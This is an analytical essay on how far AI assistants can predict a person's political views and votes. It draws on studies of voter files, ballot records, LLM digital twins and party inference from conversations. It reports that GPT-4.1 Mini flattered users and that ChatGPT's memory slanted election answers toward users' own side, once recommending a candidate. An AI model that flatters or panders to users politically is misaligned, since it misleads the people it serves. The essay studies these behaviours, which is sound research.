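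A summary can also leave out information needed to interpret it correctly. In some of the Chilean prompts, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia gave the person's left-right placement as a number without saying which end of the scale was left. Qwen3-32B then divided the proposals between left and right in roughly the opposite way to real Chileans. Adding the words "extreme left" and "extreme right" changed 28% of its choices and raised the correlation with the human pattern from about −0.45 to about 0.4. This made the overall political pattern much more realistic, but agreement with individual people rose by only four percentage points.

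### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on new examples. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the model's original internal numbers (its weights) unchanged and trains a much smaller set of adjustments to them. A developer can fine-tune one model on a whole population or a separate model for each person, which are very different kinds of personalisation.

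In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) took the first approach with 267 volunteers who had chosen between pairs of proposals during Brazil's 2022 election. They trained models on half the participants and tested them on the other half. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 77% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But the prompts included each person's demographics and political orientation, and none of their earlier choices. Both halves of the sample had also chosen among the same 67 proposals, so the models could learn which proposals were popular. The Chilean results show that popularity alone can predict choices quite well, but for a new measure there are no past choices to show how popular it is.

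Fine-tuning a separate model for each person uses that person's own answers, but there are rarely enough of them. With a few dozen examples and hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, a model can memorise the answers without learning anything that carries over to a new question. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, reduced the problem by splitting the adjustments into a part that everybody shares and a small personal part:

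*W* = *W*₀ + *U*(*Σ* + *C*)*V*ᵀ + *ab*ᵀ

*W*₀ holds the original weights. *U*, *Σ* and *V* come from fine-tuning on everyone's survey answers, and only *C*, *a* and *b* differ from person to person. *C* changes how strongly each shared pattern counts for that person, while *a* and *b* allow one departure from those patterns. In a typical configuration, each block of weights needs about 12,000 numbers per person, compared with about 524,000 for an earlier method that trained separate adjustments for each user.

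Like matrix factorisation, this kind of fine-tuning combines shared directions with personal positions. It has a similar limitation, in that it works best when people have answered the same questions, because the program uses those answers to learn the shared part. Fine-tuning also makes a record harder to inspect or correct than a stored summary, because a user can't find and delete a false statement among thousands of adjusted weights.

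### Why the same votes can have different reasons

All these methods start from behaviour, but different goals can produce the same behaviour. The user in the example may have voted yes three times because they want better public services. Or they may want lower taxes but follow the local newspaper's recommendations without reading the measures. Both explanations fit the record, and they give the same prediction for the housing bond if the newspaper supports it but opposite predictions if it doesn't.

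A standard ideal-point method ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the most left-wing members of the House, as more conservative than 69% of Democrats in the 2019–2020 session. In *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025) attribute this to protest votes. In November 2021, for example, Ocasio-Cortez and five allies voted against an infrastructure bill to preserve leverage for a larger package of progressive policies. Conservative Republicans also voted against the bill, and the voting record does not show that the two groups had different reasons.

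Seo and colleagues add a term to the formula that can shift a legislator's probability of voting yes on a particular bill, and they penalise every use of it. The method therefore assumes that a vote is sincere unless it is far out of line with the rest of the legislator's record. With this assumption, it places Ocasio-Cortez in the Democratic Party's progressive wing.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person as a combination of a goal and a "planner", which turns the goal into actions and includes all of the person's habits, biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knew exactly what someone would do in every possible situation, any goal could be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the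 goal and always produces the observed behaviour. So behaviour alone can't rule out any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that a person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that they want to do exactly what they do and are therefore perfectly rational. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple. For example, a voter who wants lower taxes and votes competently for them behaves just like a voter who wants higher taxes and reliably votes for the wrong side.

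These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. As evidence, they cite the detailed and inconsistent judgements people make about what counts as a bias.

To infer someone's goals from their behaviour, an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The ideal-point model makes one such assumption, that people vote for the outcome closer to their ideal point, apart from random errors. This is often reasonable, but the model can give the wrong answer when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because it will count the mistake as a preference.

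Knowing how a person reached a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. Alice may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob will probably lose. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but someone who could see whether Alice was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which goal she had.

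An assistant can't observe its user's thinking in this way, but it can ask for reasons. The theorem also covers the reply, since answering is itself behaviour, so asking helps only if we assume that people report their reasons fairly honestly and accurately. We make that assumption about each other all the time, and it is usually a good one, although participants in the choice blindness experiments sincerely defended positions they had never taken.

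Votes can still be predictable when the reasons for them are unknown. The observer in the theorem can predict everything the person will do but can't tell what the person wants. An assistant that only has to predict its user's next vote doesn't need to know the user's reasons if all the plausible ones lead to the same vote. It does need to know them when they lead to different votes, as when the newspaper opposes the bond, or when it is supposed to help its user vote better. Someone who often misreads double negatives on the ballot will sometimes vote against what they want. A perfect prediction of that person's votes would include these mistakes, but an assistant couldn't recognise them as mistakes without knowing what the person was trying to achieve.

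## How much does a person's voting history reveal?

The assistant in the invented city had a record of how its user voted on three earlier measures. In a real public election, an assistant usually wouldn't have this information, because the ballot is secret. Official lists show who voted and anonymous ballots show how people voted, but neither record links a person to their choices.

### What an assistant could find out

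US states keep records of who is registered to vote and which elections each person voted in. Private vendors combine these records into commercial voter files and add data from other sources. The files show turnout in every state, party registration in states where people register by party, and sometimes which party's primary a person voted in. They don't show which candidates a person chose or how they voted on ballot measures.

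Vendors fill part of this gap by estimating each person's party from demographics, turnout and other information. Pew Research Center's *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (2018) tested five vendors' files on members of Pew's survey panel, who had already stated their party. Each vendor found between 50% and 79% of the 3,985 panellists who had given their names. Among the panellists each vendor found, the best file identified the right party for 76% and the worst for 59%. Only 3% of panellists leaned towards neither party, so always naming the larger party would have been right about half the time or slightly more. The most accurate file also found the most panellists, but it correctly labelled only about 60% of all 3,985.

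All the files identified Democrats more reliably than Republicans. The best one correctly identified 85% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Pew attributes part of the difference to Black Americans, who are easier to classify because a large majority identify with or lean towards the Democrats. The figures are eight years old, and vendors' models may have improved. But even a perfect file would give an assistant only a party label, with all the weaknesses described earlier. Pew Research Center's *What voter files can tell us about trends in party registration* (2018) recommends asking people directly as the best way to learn their attitudes.

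Turnout histories have gaps too, because vendors lose track of people who move or change their names. Vendors' predictions of who would vote were also sometimes far off. In one file, the quarter of panellists rated least likely to vote in 2016 had an average predicted chance of 27%, but 68% of them voted.

A user could tell an assistant how they voted, but people's reports of their own votes are unreliable. In Pew's study, 12% of eligible adults said they had voted in 2016 although none of the five files recorded it. People are also less likely to remember correctly whom they supported for minor offices, which are the races an assistant would find hardest to reconstruct. An assistant that helped its user prepare for the election would know what they discussed and perhaps how the user intended to vote, but not how they actually voted.

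Votes in other organisations may be easier to see. Many DAOs publish each vote beside the account that cast it, so an agent like the one Buterin proposes could start with its user's voting history. Companies or their vote-counters can often see how shareholders voted, and large US investment funds have to publish their votes. These records are most useful for predicting further votes in the same organisation. An assistant could infer little about its user's position on rent control from a long history of votes on a DAO's software budget.

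### From candidates to ballot measures

Many US counties scan paper ballots and keep an electronic copy of each voter's choices, known as a cast vote record, without the voter's name. *Cast vote records* (Kuriwaki, Reece and colleagues, 2024) compiles these records for 42.7 million people who voted in 20 states in the 2020 general election. Leaving out names keeps almost all of these choices anonymous. But if only three people in a precinct used a particular version of the ballot and all three chose the same candidate, anyone with the public list of voters could work out how they voted. This exposed at most 5,391 of about 167 million choices, and Kuriwaki and colleagues merged precincts in the data to hide them.

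Researchers can use the ballots in such a database to estimate how much an assistant would learn if its user shared their own ballot, although the assistant can't look that ballot up there.

A person's voting history reveals a lot about how they vote in other partisan races. In battleground states, only 1.9% of people who voted solidly Republican for Congress and the state legislature chose Joe Biden for president, and 1.2% of those who voted solidly Democratic chose Donald Trump. Voters cross party lines more often for some local offices. *Ticket Splitting in a Nationalized Era* (Kuriwaki, 2025) found that 5% to 7% of voters split their ticket in US House races, compared with about 15% to 20% in a typical race for sheriff.

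Kuriwaki and colleagues left ballot measures out of their database because they lacked standardised official results to check them against. Several of the same researchers studied measures separately in *How Partisan Are U.S. Local Elections?* (Conevska, Hirano and colleagues, 2025), using ballots from over 50 million voters. They classed people as Democrats or Republicans by their votes for federal offices and compared how the two groups voted on everything else. Party explained more than 80% of the variation in votes within partisan state and local races, but less than 10% in local ballot measures.

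In an online appendix, Conevska and colleagues report the average gap between the parties for each type of contest. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans vote yes, for example, the gap is 20 percentage points. We can use the gap *g*, written as a fraction, to calculate the accuracy of predicting votes from party alone. If a contest is evenly split and there are as many Democrats as Republicans, these predictions are right (1 + *g*)/2 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

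| Type of contest | Average gap between parties | Accuracy from party alone, if evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| State offices, with party labels | 91 points | 96% |
| Local offices, with party labels | 85 points | 93% |
| State offices, without party labels | 33 points | 67% |
| Local offices, without party labels | 22 points | 61% |
| State ballot measures | 32 points | 66% |
| Local ballot measures | 18 points | 59% |

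A person's votes for Congress therefore predict their vote for state legislator very well but their vote on a local levy poorly. The figure for local measures is even slightly below the 62% that Lauderdale and colleagues' estimates imply for an assistant that knows someone's exact ideal point on one dimension.

Knowing a person's party may not help predict their vote on a measure when majorities of both parties take the same side. Suppose 74% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans support a parks levy. Despite the 18-point gap, "yes" is the best guess for a member of either party.

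The gaps between types of contest don't seem to result from the method. Conevska and colleagues found the same pattern with a measure that handles lopsided contests better, and with one that counted people who left a contest blank. In Michigan, where voters can choose a party's whole slate with a single mark, defining party by that mark gave similar results. State measures vary widely around their 32-point average, since the two on the Michigan ballots divided the parties by only about seven points. The results may also slightly overstate how well an assistant could predict a person's votes, because the definition of party leaves out people who split their votes for federal offices, whose other choices are probably harder to predict.

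These ballot records are anonymous, so researchers can't follow a voter from one election to the next or measure how much an assistant would gain from a longer history. Past votes on measures may be much more informative than votes for candidates. Conevska and colleagues found some structure in how people voted on different local spending measures, and how partisan the voting was depended on the service being funded, such as schools, roads or housing. A user's opposition to three road levies might therefore be better evidence of their position on a fourth than any party label.

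A detailed measure of a person's ideology improves predictions more for some state ballot propositions than for others. *Ballot Box Representation* (2024) describes two surveys of Californians shortly before the 2016 and 2020 elections. Respondents gave their positions on policies that had divided state legislators, 34 in the first survey and 20 in the second, and on five upcoming ballot propositions. A one-dimensional ideal-point model matched 83% of the answers on the 2016 propositions and 75% on the 2020 ones. The study's reported error reductions imply that always guessing the majority answer would have matched about 79% and 70%.

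The gain of four or five points came mostly from a few propositions. On replacing money bail, the model was right 81% of the time, compared with about 68% for the majority guess. On classifying app-based drivers as independent contractors, it did slightly worse than the majority guess. Adding dimensions to the model seldom improved its predictions. A real forecast would probably do worse overall, because the model was tested on the same answers it had used to estimate people's positions.

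A follow-up experiment with 998 other Californians found that people's answers on a proposition fit their ideology better when they were given either the name of the party that supported it or a nonpartisan description of its likely effects. The same voter may therefore be more predictable at the end of a campaign than at the beginning. An assistant that explains a measure could also change its user's vote, possibly to the one it had predicted.

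### Predicting choices from a political label

The Brazilian experiment by Gudiño and colleagues is a more direct test of whether language models can predict policy choices. Its 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, about 33 each. Most of the 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, the left-wing Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and the right-wing Jair Bolsonaro. LLaMA-2 7B predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, compared with 70.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 69% each for Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B. All of these models are now long superseded.

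Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes people want everything their side proposes. The rule predicts that a left-wing participant will always pick a proposal from Lula's programme over one that isn't in it, and that a conservative will do the same for Bolsonaro's. For left-wing participants and Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time. All six models were right at least 80% of the time, and LLaMA-2 was 15 percentage points more accurate than the rule. Across both camps and both programmes, the models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved left-wing participants choosing proposals from Bolsonaro's programme.

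The bundle rule's 71% is evidence that a vote for a candidate is a weak sign of support for the candidate's whole programme. If a left-wing voter sided with Lula's proposal 71% of the time, and each choice were independent, they would side with all five of his proposals only 18% of the time. An assistant that treated a vote for Lula as support for all five would usually be wrong about at least one.

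The study provides less evidence about whether an assistant can learn from its user's history. The models predicted the choices of people who were new to them, using only those people's demographics and self-reported ideology. The 76.7% therefore measures how well a model can combine a short description of someone with what it has learned from other people. An assistant with access to its user's own choices might do better, but this test doesn't measure by how much.

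Gudiño and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo some of each person's own choices. This version reproduced the popularity of the proposals across the whole group better than versions without those choices. But this group-level result doesn't show how often the model was right about each person.

It is also unclear how much the models inferred about individuals beyond their politics. When both proposals came from the same candidate's programme, the bundle rule couldn't make a prediction, and the models were right 65% to 77% of the time. Gudiño and colleagues take results like these as evidence that the models captured views that party lines miss. The models may have done so, but they could also have relied on which proposals were popular with nearly everyone. Always picking the proposal that was more popular in the training half would have been a more demanding baseline.

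The most accurate models could also be inconsistent. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon 7B generally picked the same proposal more than 70% of the time when the order of the two proposals was reversed. An AI delegate with this weakness could vote differently if the ballot listed the options in a different order.

All six models were more accurate for left-wing participants than for centrists or conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without. The sample contained more left-wing participants than conservatives, but the differences remained when Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on equal numbers from each group. Differences by age and sex were less consistent, and some models predicted women better while others predicted men better. The subgroup results come from a small set of volunteers, and all six models were tested on the same people, so their similar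 results are weaker evidence than similar results from six separate studies would be.

Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for use in a full system of this kind. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) repeats that judgement in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the Brazilian study. But the dissertation's chapter on Brazil uses the same models as before, so the judgement is not based on a test of current ones. In a new chapter on policy, Gudiño-Rosero asks for whom a digital twin is accurate and under what political conditions, and argues against handing political decisions to autonomous AI. One alternative suggested there is to model elected representatives instead of citizens. Their votes and speeches are already public, so the system would have a substantial record without collecting private information about voters.

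### Why a vote is hard to interpret

Even a complete and accurate list of someone's votes would be hard for an assistant to interpret. Gudiño-Rosero describes a vote for a party or politician as "only an indirect signal" of what a person thinks about individual policies. Because each candidate offers a bundle of positions, someone who votes solely on abortion and someone who votes solely on taxes may have identical voting histories, even though each might oppose the policy the other was voting for.

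Voters also judge candidates on qualities other than policy, such as competence, likeability and past performance. Kuriwaki attributes much of the ticket splitting in state and local races to incumbents' advantages and large differences in candidate quality. Suppose a Democrat votes for a Republican sheriff who has run the department well for ten years. An assistant that inferred conservative views on crime from this vote might give the wrong advice on a sentencing measure. It would need to know something about the candidates to recognise that the vote was mostly based on the sheriff's record.

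Tactical voting is hard to detect. A voter may prefer a minor-party candidate but choose the less objectionable of the two who could win, and that vote looks the same as sincere support. Party registration can also mislead, because someone who lives where one party always wins may register with it to vote in its primary. Ranked ballots reveal more, since voters can put a minor candidate first and still state a preference between the main contenders. But each candidate holds many positions, and a ranking doesn't show which of them the voter supports.

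People can vote no on a ballot measure for different reasons, even though it concerns only one proposal. If a measure would replace money bail with releases based on an assessment of risk, one voter may oppose it because they want to keep bail. Another may want to abolish bail but distrust the risk assessments, and a third may not have understood the text and preferred to leave the law alone. The assistant would store the same "no" for all three. If the next measure abolished bail without introducing risk assessments, the first would probably oppose it, the second would probably support it, and the third might vote either way depending on how clearly it was written.

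A blank on a ballot is also hard to interpret. The voter may have been undecided, uninterested or unaware of the question, or a scanner may have failed to read the mark.

An assistant that helps its user vote also affects the voting history it later learns from. Suppose it recommends a position on 12 obscure measures, and the user, who has no time to study them, follows every recommendation. Its record now contains 12 more votes that match its predictions. These votes show that the user trusts the assistant, but they are very weak evidence that it understood the user's views. If it counts them like any other votes, it will become more confident without having learned much. To avoid this, it would have to record which votes followed its advice and give them less weight than choices the user made alone.

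## How much do ordinary conversations reveal?

An assistant is likely to have far more of its user's conversations than records of their votes. Few of those conversations will be about ballot measures, so it would have to infer the user's politics from whatever else they talk about. Most research on this problem has tried to predict a person's party or general ideology rather than their stated position on a policy. Much of it has used public social media posts, which researchers can collect more easily than private conversations with an assistant.

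### Partisans are easier to read

Facebook Likes, which show approval of a page or post, gave an early sign of how much people reveal without discussing politics. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, trained a model on the Likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. Labelling people one at a time is harder because there is nobody to compare them with. If the model's scores for each party follow bell curves of the same width, 85% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 77% on individuals.

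Many people leave no such trail. *Parsimonious data*, a Danish study, used people's Likes on posts by parties and politicians to predict how they would vote. Of the 1,216 survey respondents who shared their Facebook identity, only 659 had both liked at least one of these posts and planned to vote for a party in parliament. An assistant would also have to serve the other 46%, whom the study left out.

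Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, compared three sets of users with different levels of political engagement. They found that methods with reported accuracies above 90% were right barely 65% of the time for normal users. Earlier researchers had mostly tested their methods on people whose politics were easy to establish, and those people were also easier to classify. Models trained on one set of users also failed on users with a different level of political engagement. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, reported that prediction from social media posts had still succeeded only in distinguishing publicly declared liberals from publicly declared conservatives.

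### Guessing party from forum posts

These older methods needed data from many people whose politics researchers already knew. A large language model learns links between politics and everyday life from its training text, so anyone can ask it to guess. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both since superseded.

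Lee and colleagues used two collections of posts. The first contained 22,265 arguments from Debate.org, a website where pairs of users argued for and against a proposition. They were written by 3,511 people who had identified themselves as Democrats or Republicans. The second contained comments by 1,992 users of Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers labelled them by whether they took part in r/Conservative or r/democrats. They then removed all comments from those two forums and had the models guess the labels from the rest.

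Each text given to the models was everything a person wrote in one debate, or all of their collected comments in one Reddit forum. For each text, the models had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. From a single text, they did only modestly better than chance. GPT-4o's macro F1 was 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama's was 0.619 and 0.534, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

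Combining a person's texts helped considerably. The best method was usually to keep only the texts on which the model was most confident and take the majority answer among them. GPT-4o scored as follows with this method.

| Texts | Macro F1 from one text | Macro F1 from all of a person's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, non-political | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Debate.org, political | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Reddit, non-political | 0.61 | 0.80 |
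| Reddit, political | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Both samples were almost evenly split between the parties, so these scores roughly equal the share of people classified correctly. GPT-4o used supposedly non-political forums to identify the party of roughly four in five Reddit users.

The Reddit users had written an average of 21 non-political texts each, but the best method used only 2.4 of them. This suggests that a long record is useful mainly because it is more likely to contain a few revealing passages. When Lee and colleagues scored the models on a fifth of the data at a time, GPT-4o's score on non-political Reddit texts fell from 0.80 to 0.69, probably because it had fewer texts from each person.

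The models' guesses tended to be more accurate when their stated confidence was higher. GPT-4o did about as well as a coin toss on the texts where it reported the least confidence, and its macro F1 was above 0.8 on those where it reported the most. Most of the Reddit texts received low confidence ratings. An assistant might use such ratings to decide when not to guess, though the prompt in this study didn't allow the models to decline.

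On single non-political texts from Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.619, which was not significantly better than the 0.612 scored by a conventional program trained on word frequencies. GPT-4o clearly beat the program once Lee and colleagues combined each person's texts. It also needed no labelled examples, which makes this kind of profiling much easier to do, with or without the person's consent.

### How political were the non-political posts?

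Lee and colleagues defined "non-political" broadly, as every category except "Politics". On Debate.org, people's arguments about religion revealed their party almost as well as their arguments about politics did, with scores of 0.742 and 0.750. Science (0.698) and health (0.687) were also informative, and sport, music, fashion and films were less so. The words that went with confident guesses included "abortion" in debates about health and "tax" in debates about economics, so some of the debates counted as non-political were about political issues.

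The Reddit categories had the same problem. GPT-4o sorted the forums by their descriptions and put r/climateskeptics under science, r/Anarcho_Capitalism under philosophy and r/MarchAgainstNazis under society. Some other clues were cultural. Mentions of Tesla in car forums and of Taylor Swift in music forums were associated with more confident guesses.

To check how much this mattered, Lee and colleagues trained a program to recognise political texts and removed those it found from the non-political categories. For the half of users set aside for this check, GPT-4o's score based on all of a person's remaining texts was 0.67 on Debate.org and 0.72 on Reddit. The filter was imperfect, especially on Reddit, so some political content probably remained. But 0.72 is still well above chance, and people seem likely to reveal something about their party when they talk about other things.

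### Whom the sample left out

The choice of participants probably made the task easier. Everyone was a Democrat or a Republican, and the prompt allowed only those two answers. On Debate.org, only about 8% of the 42,906 debaters had stated that they belonged to either party. On Reddit, Lee and colleagues kept people whose comments in r/Conservative or r/democrats had received more approval than disapproval on average. This made the labels more trustworthy, but it favoured people who say things their own side agrees with. A conservative who often argues with other conservatives would be less likely to qualify and would also be harder to classify.

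Accuracy hardly changed when Lee and colleagues varied how much approval a person needed. But every Reddit user in the comparison had chosen to comment in a partisan forum, so the comparison doesn't show how well the models would do with people who avoid such forums. Lee and colleagues warn that their participants were more willing than average to signal their politics.

The lack of true independents may be a fairly small gap, since only 3% of the Pew panellists described earlier leaned towards neither party. A bigger gap is the absence of the many people who support a party but seldom show it. Cohen and Ruths's results suggest that accuracy could be much lower for these people, but their study tested older methods on Twitter, so it can't be used to calculate the drop for GPT-4o.

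Even someone's true party, as the ballot records showed, predicts their vote on an evenly split local measure only about 59% of the time. If an assistant has to guess the party and is right 80% of the time, its accuracy on the measure falls to

0.80 × 0.59 + 0.20 × 0.41 ≈ 0.55

The second term covers people whose party the assistant gets wrong but whose vote it happens to get right. For a state measure, the same calculation gives about 60%, compared with 66% for someone who knows the person's party. The calculation assumes that people whose party is hard to guess vote like other members of that party, which is probably too optimistic. An assistant would do better if its user had talked about the measure's subject, but Lee and colleagues didn't test predictions of positions on particular issues.

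### What people tell an assistant

In online debates, people state opinions and try to persuade others, but they usually go to an assistant to get something done, such as fixing a spreadsheet or rewriting an email. Their requests may not express their views at all. A student who asks for the best arguments against rent control may have been assigned that side in a class debate. However, people may also tell an assistant things about their health, money or family that they would never post in public, and some of these may be related to how they vote.

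Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations of this kind for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They built a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and asked US college students to use it for two weeks for anything they would normally ask a language model. The 38 students who completed the study made an average of 90 queries each, with totals ranging from 14 to 277.

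Very little of what the participants discussed was openly political. Twenty of the 38 asked for help with writing and communication, and 16 asked about personal finance. Only three discussed geopolitics, and another three discussed political leaders. Many of the other topics came from coursework, including statistics, plant experiments and blood tests.

After the two weeks, Jain and colleagues gave each person's conversations to GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both now superseded. They asked each model to infer as much as possible about the person's political views and describe them in a paragraph. Twenty-seven participants (71%) rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description as at least somewhat accurate, and 17 (45%) said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's.

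Both figures are imprecise because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 55% to 83% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from about 30% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could also decline to guess, which they did far more often for politics than for personality. The percentages count a refusal as a failure, even though an assistant that admits it doesn't know its user's politics is much safer than one that makes something up. The 45% therefore does not mean that Claude Sonnet 4 misdescribed everyone else.

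### Would people accept any description?

People often accept descriptions of themselves too readily, especially vague and flattering ones. In a demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave each of his students what they believed was an individual personality sketch. The students all received the same sketch, but on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5.

In Jain and colleagues' survey, one model described a person as having "a practical, centrist mindset", who valued evidence and was open to nuanced discussion. Few people would object to that description, and it doesn't indicate how the person would vote on a carbon tax. The other model declined to infer anything about the same person, because the conversations had been about statistics, programming, lab results and professional emails.

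The 71% looks less impressive against a simple baseline. Jain and colleagues deliberately recruited people with a range of politics, and 23 of the 38 called themselves liberal, moderate or conservative without adding "very". If all 23 had rated a description of a thoughtful moderate as at least somewhat accurate, a model could have scored 61% by giving everyone that description. That is a guess, because Jain and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate a description written for somebody else.

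Other results in the study suggest that people may have preferred GPT-4.1 Mini's portraits partly because the model tends to flatter people and write things they agree with. Jain and colleagues gave the models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Without any information about the user, GPT-4.1 Mini did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong in 73% of its answers, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 4. Participants also rated GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations of political topics as closer to their own views than Claude Sonnet 4's, even when neither model had seen their conversations.

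Some evidence also suggests that the portraits contained real information. Participants compared two explanations of the same political topic, one written with access to their conversations and one without. On average, access made no significant difference to how well an explanation matched their views. But when participants had said that the model understood their politics, the version written with access tended to match their views better. Each extra point on the five-point scale of understanding was associated with an increase in similarity of 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini, on a four-point scale. This association would be hard to explain if the portraits were only flattery.

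I would therefore read the study as weak evidence that two weeks of ordinary use tells a model something about many people's general outlook.

It did not test whether either model could predict a participant's answer to a policy question, as an assistant advising on a ballot would have to do.

### What ChatGPT's memory changes

Two studies have examined whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats affects what it tells people about politics.

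Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, invented a Republican and a Democratic user and gave each an opinion on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. They never told ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) which party either user supported. They then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account that had expressed no opinions.

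The answers differed in ways that matched the users' parties. The words "economy" and "local" appeared more often in answers for the Republican user, and "democracy" and "global" in answers for the Democratic user. This happened both when ChatGPT stored the opinions in its memory and when the researchers typed them into its settings as standing instructions. The answers for the user without opinions were most similar to those for the Democratic user with standing instructions. An assistant with no information about its user may therefore not start from a neutral position.

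Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated the statements up to ten times, but ChatGPT saved none of them to memory. It saved the Democratic user's view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion, and then saved the views on diversity programmes and gun control at once. It saved nothing from the Republican user's eleven messages in favour of gun rights. ChatGPT's memory has changed since then, but the experiment shows that a stored summary can omit a view the user has stated many times.

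The invented users had stated partisan opinions on some of the most divisive issues in American politics, so the study provides little evidence about people who mostly ask for recipes. It also rewards stereotyping, because the invented users have no other opinions against which ChatGPT's guesses could be wrong, whereas a real person who supports gun rights may care a great deal about climate change. Audits in which language models play the users, such as *AI Pandering* (2026), which examined ChatGPT and Grok, may have a similar weakness if the simulated users express their politics more plainly than real people do.

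*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, used real accounts instead. In the four days before the midterm elections, the project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants first described their politics in a survey that was not shown to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote through each person's own account.

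The extension asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT gives a slightly different answer each time, so the repeats showed how much variation to expect by chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Neither model was told which answers had used memory.

With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side. The slant seemed to come mostly from what the answers emphasised. The raters found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

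The average shift is small. If answers to Democrats and Republicans each move 0.10 standard deviations in opposite directions, the two averages are 0.20 apart. Assuming the ratings follow bell curves, someone who saw only the slant of one answer could guess the user's party about 54% of the time. But individual answers can shift more. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote, one answer without memory was rated 0, while one with memory was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

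The audit is good evidence that information from past conversations affects political answers in ordinary use, even when nobody asks ChatGPT to consider the user's politics. It doesn't show that ChatGPT had inferred anyone's party. Some participants may have told ChatGPT their party in an earlier chat. ChatGPT may also have responded to another remembered detail, such as a job in farming, that is more common among one party's supporters. Turning memory off doesn't remove all personal information either, since ChatGPT often still has access to the user's name and approximate location.

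The size of the shift also doesn't measure how much ChatGPT could infer. A chatbot could identify its user's party with near certainty and still give everyone the same answer, as many people would want, or it could tailor its answers heavily to a wrong guess. Algorithms+Elections Project researchers already have participants' self-reported party, ideology and Senate vote intention. They could test inference directly by asking ChatGPT, with memory on, to predict those answers, and by adding a few questions about measures on the participants' ballots.

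## How well do a person's known answers predict the next one?

An assistant would have the best chance of predicting a user's next answer if the user had already given a long interview or answered hundreds of survey questions. Researchers have collected such records to build digital twins of real people. The twins do fairly well on questions that resemble those in the record, but on unfamiliar questions they are barely more accurate than a model that knows only a few basic facts about the person.

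### Twins built from interviews

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life, family, work and views on society. GPT-4o then used the transcript to predict that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS).

The twins' answers matched the participants' answers 69% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 81% of the time two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, a normalised score of 85%. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised score of 71%.

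In a revised version of the paper, Park and colleagues rebuilt the twins with Claude Opus 5.5, a current model. They dropped 27 questions that had appeared in the interview in almost the same words, such as which party the person supports. They also built twins from people's survey answers, leaving out the answers each twin had to predict. For comparison, they trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees, and fine-tuned a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B.

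| Method | What it knew about the person | Learned from other people's answers to the same question? | Accuracy on 150 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Age, gender, race, party and ideology | No | 60.4% |
| Boosted trees | The same five facts | Yes | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Other survey answers | No | 69.3% |
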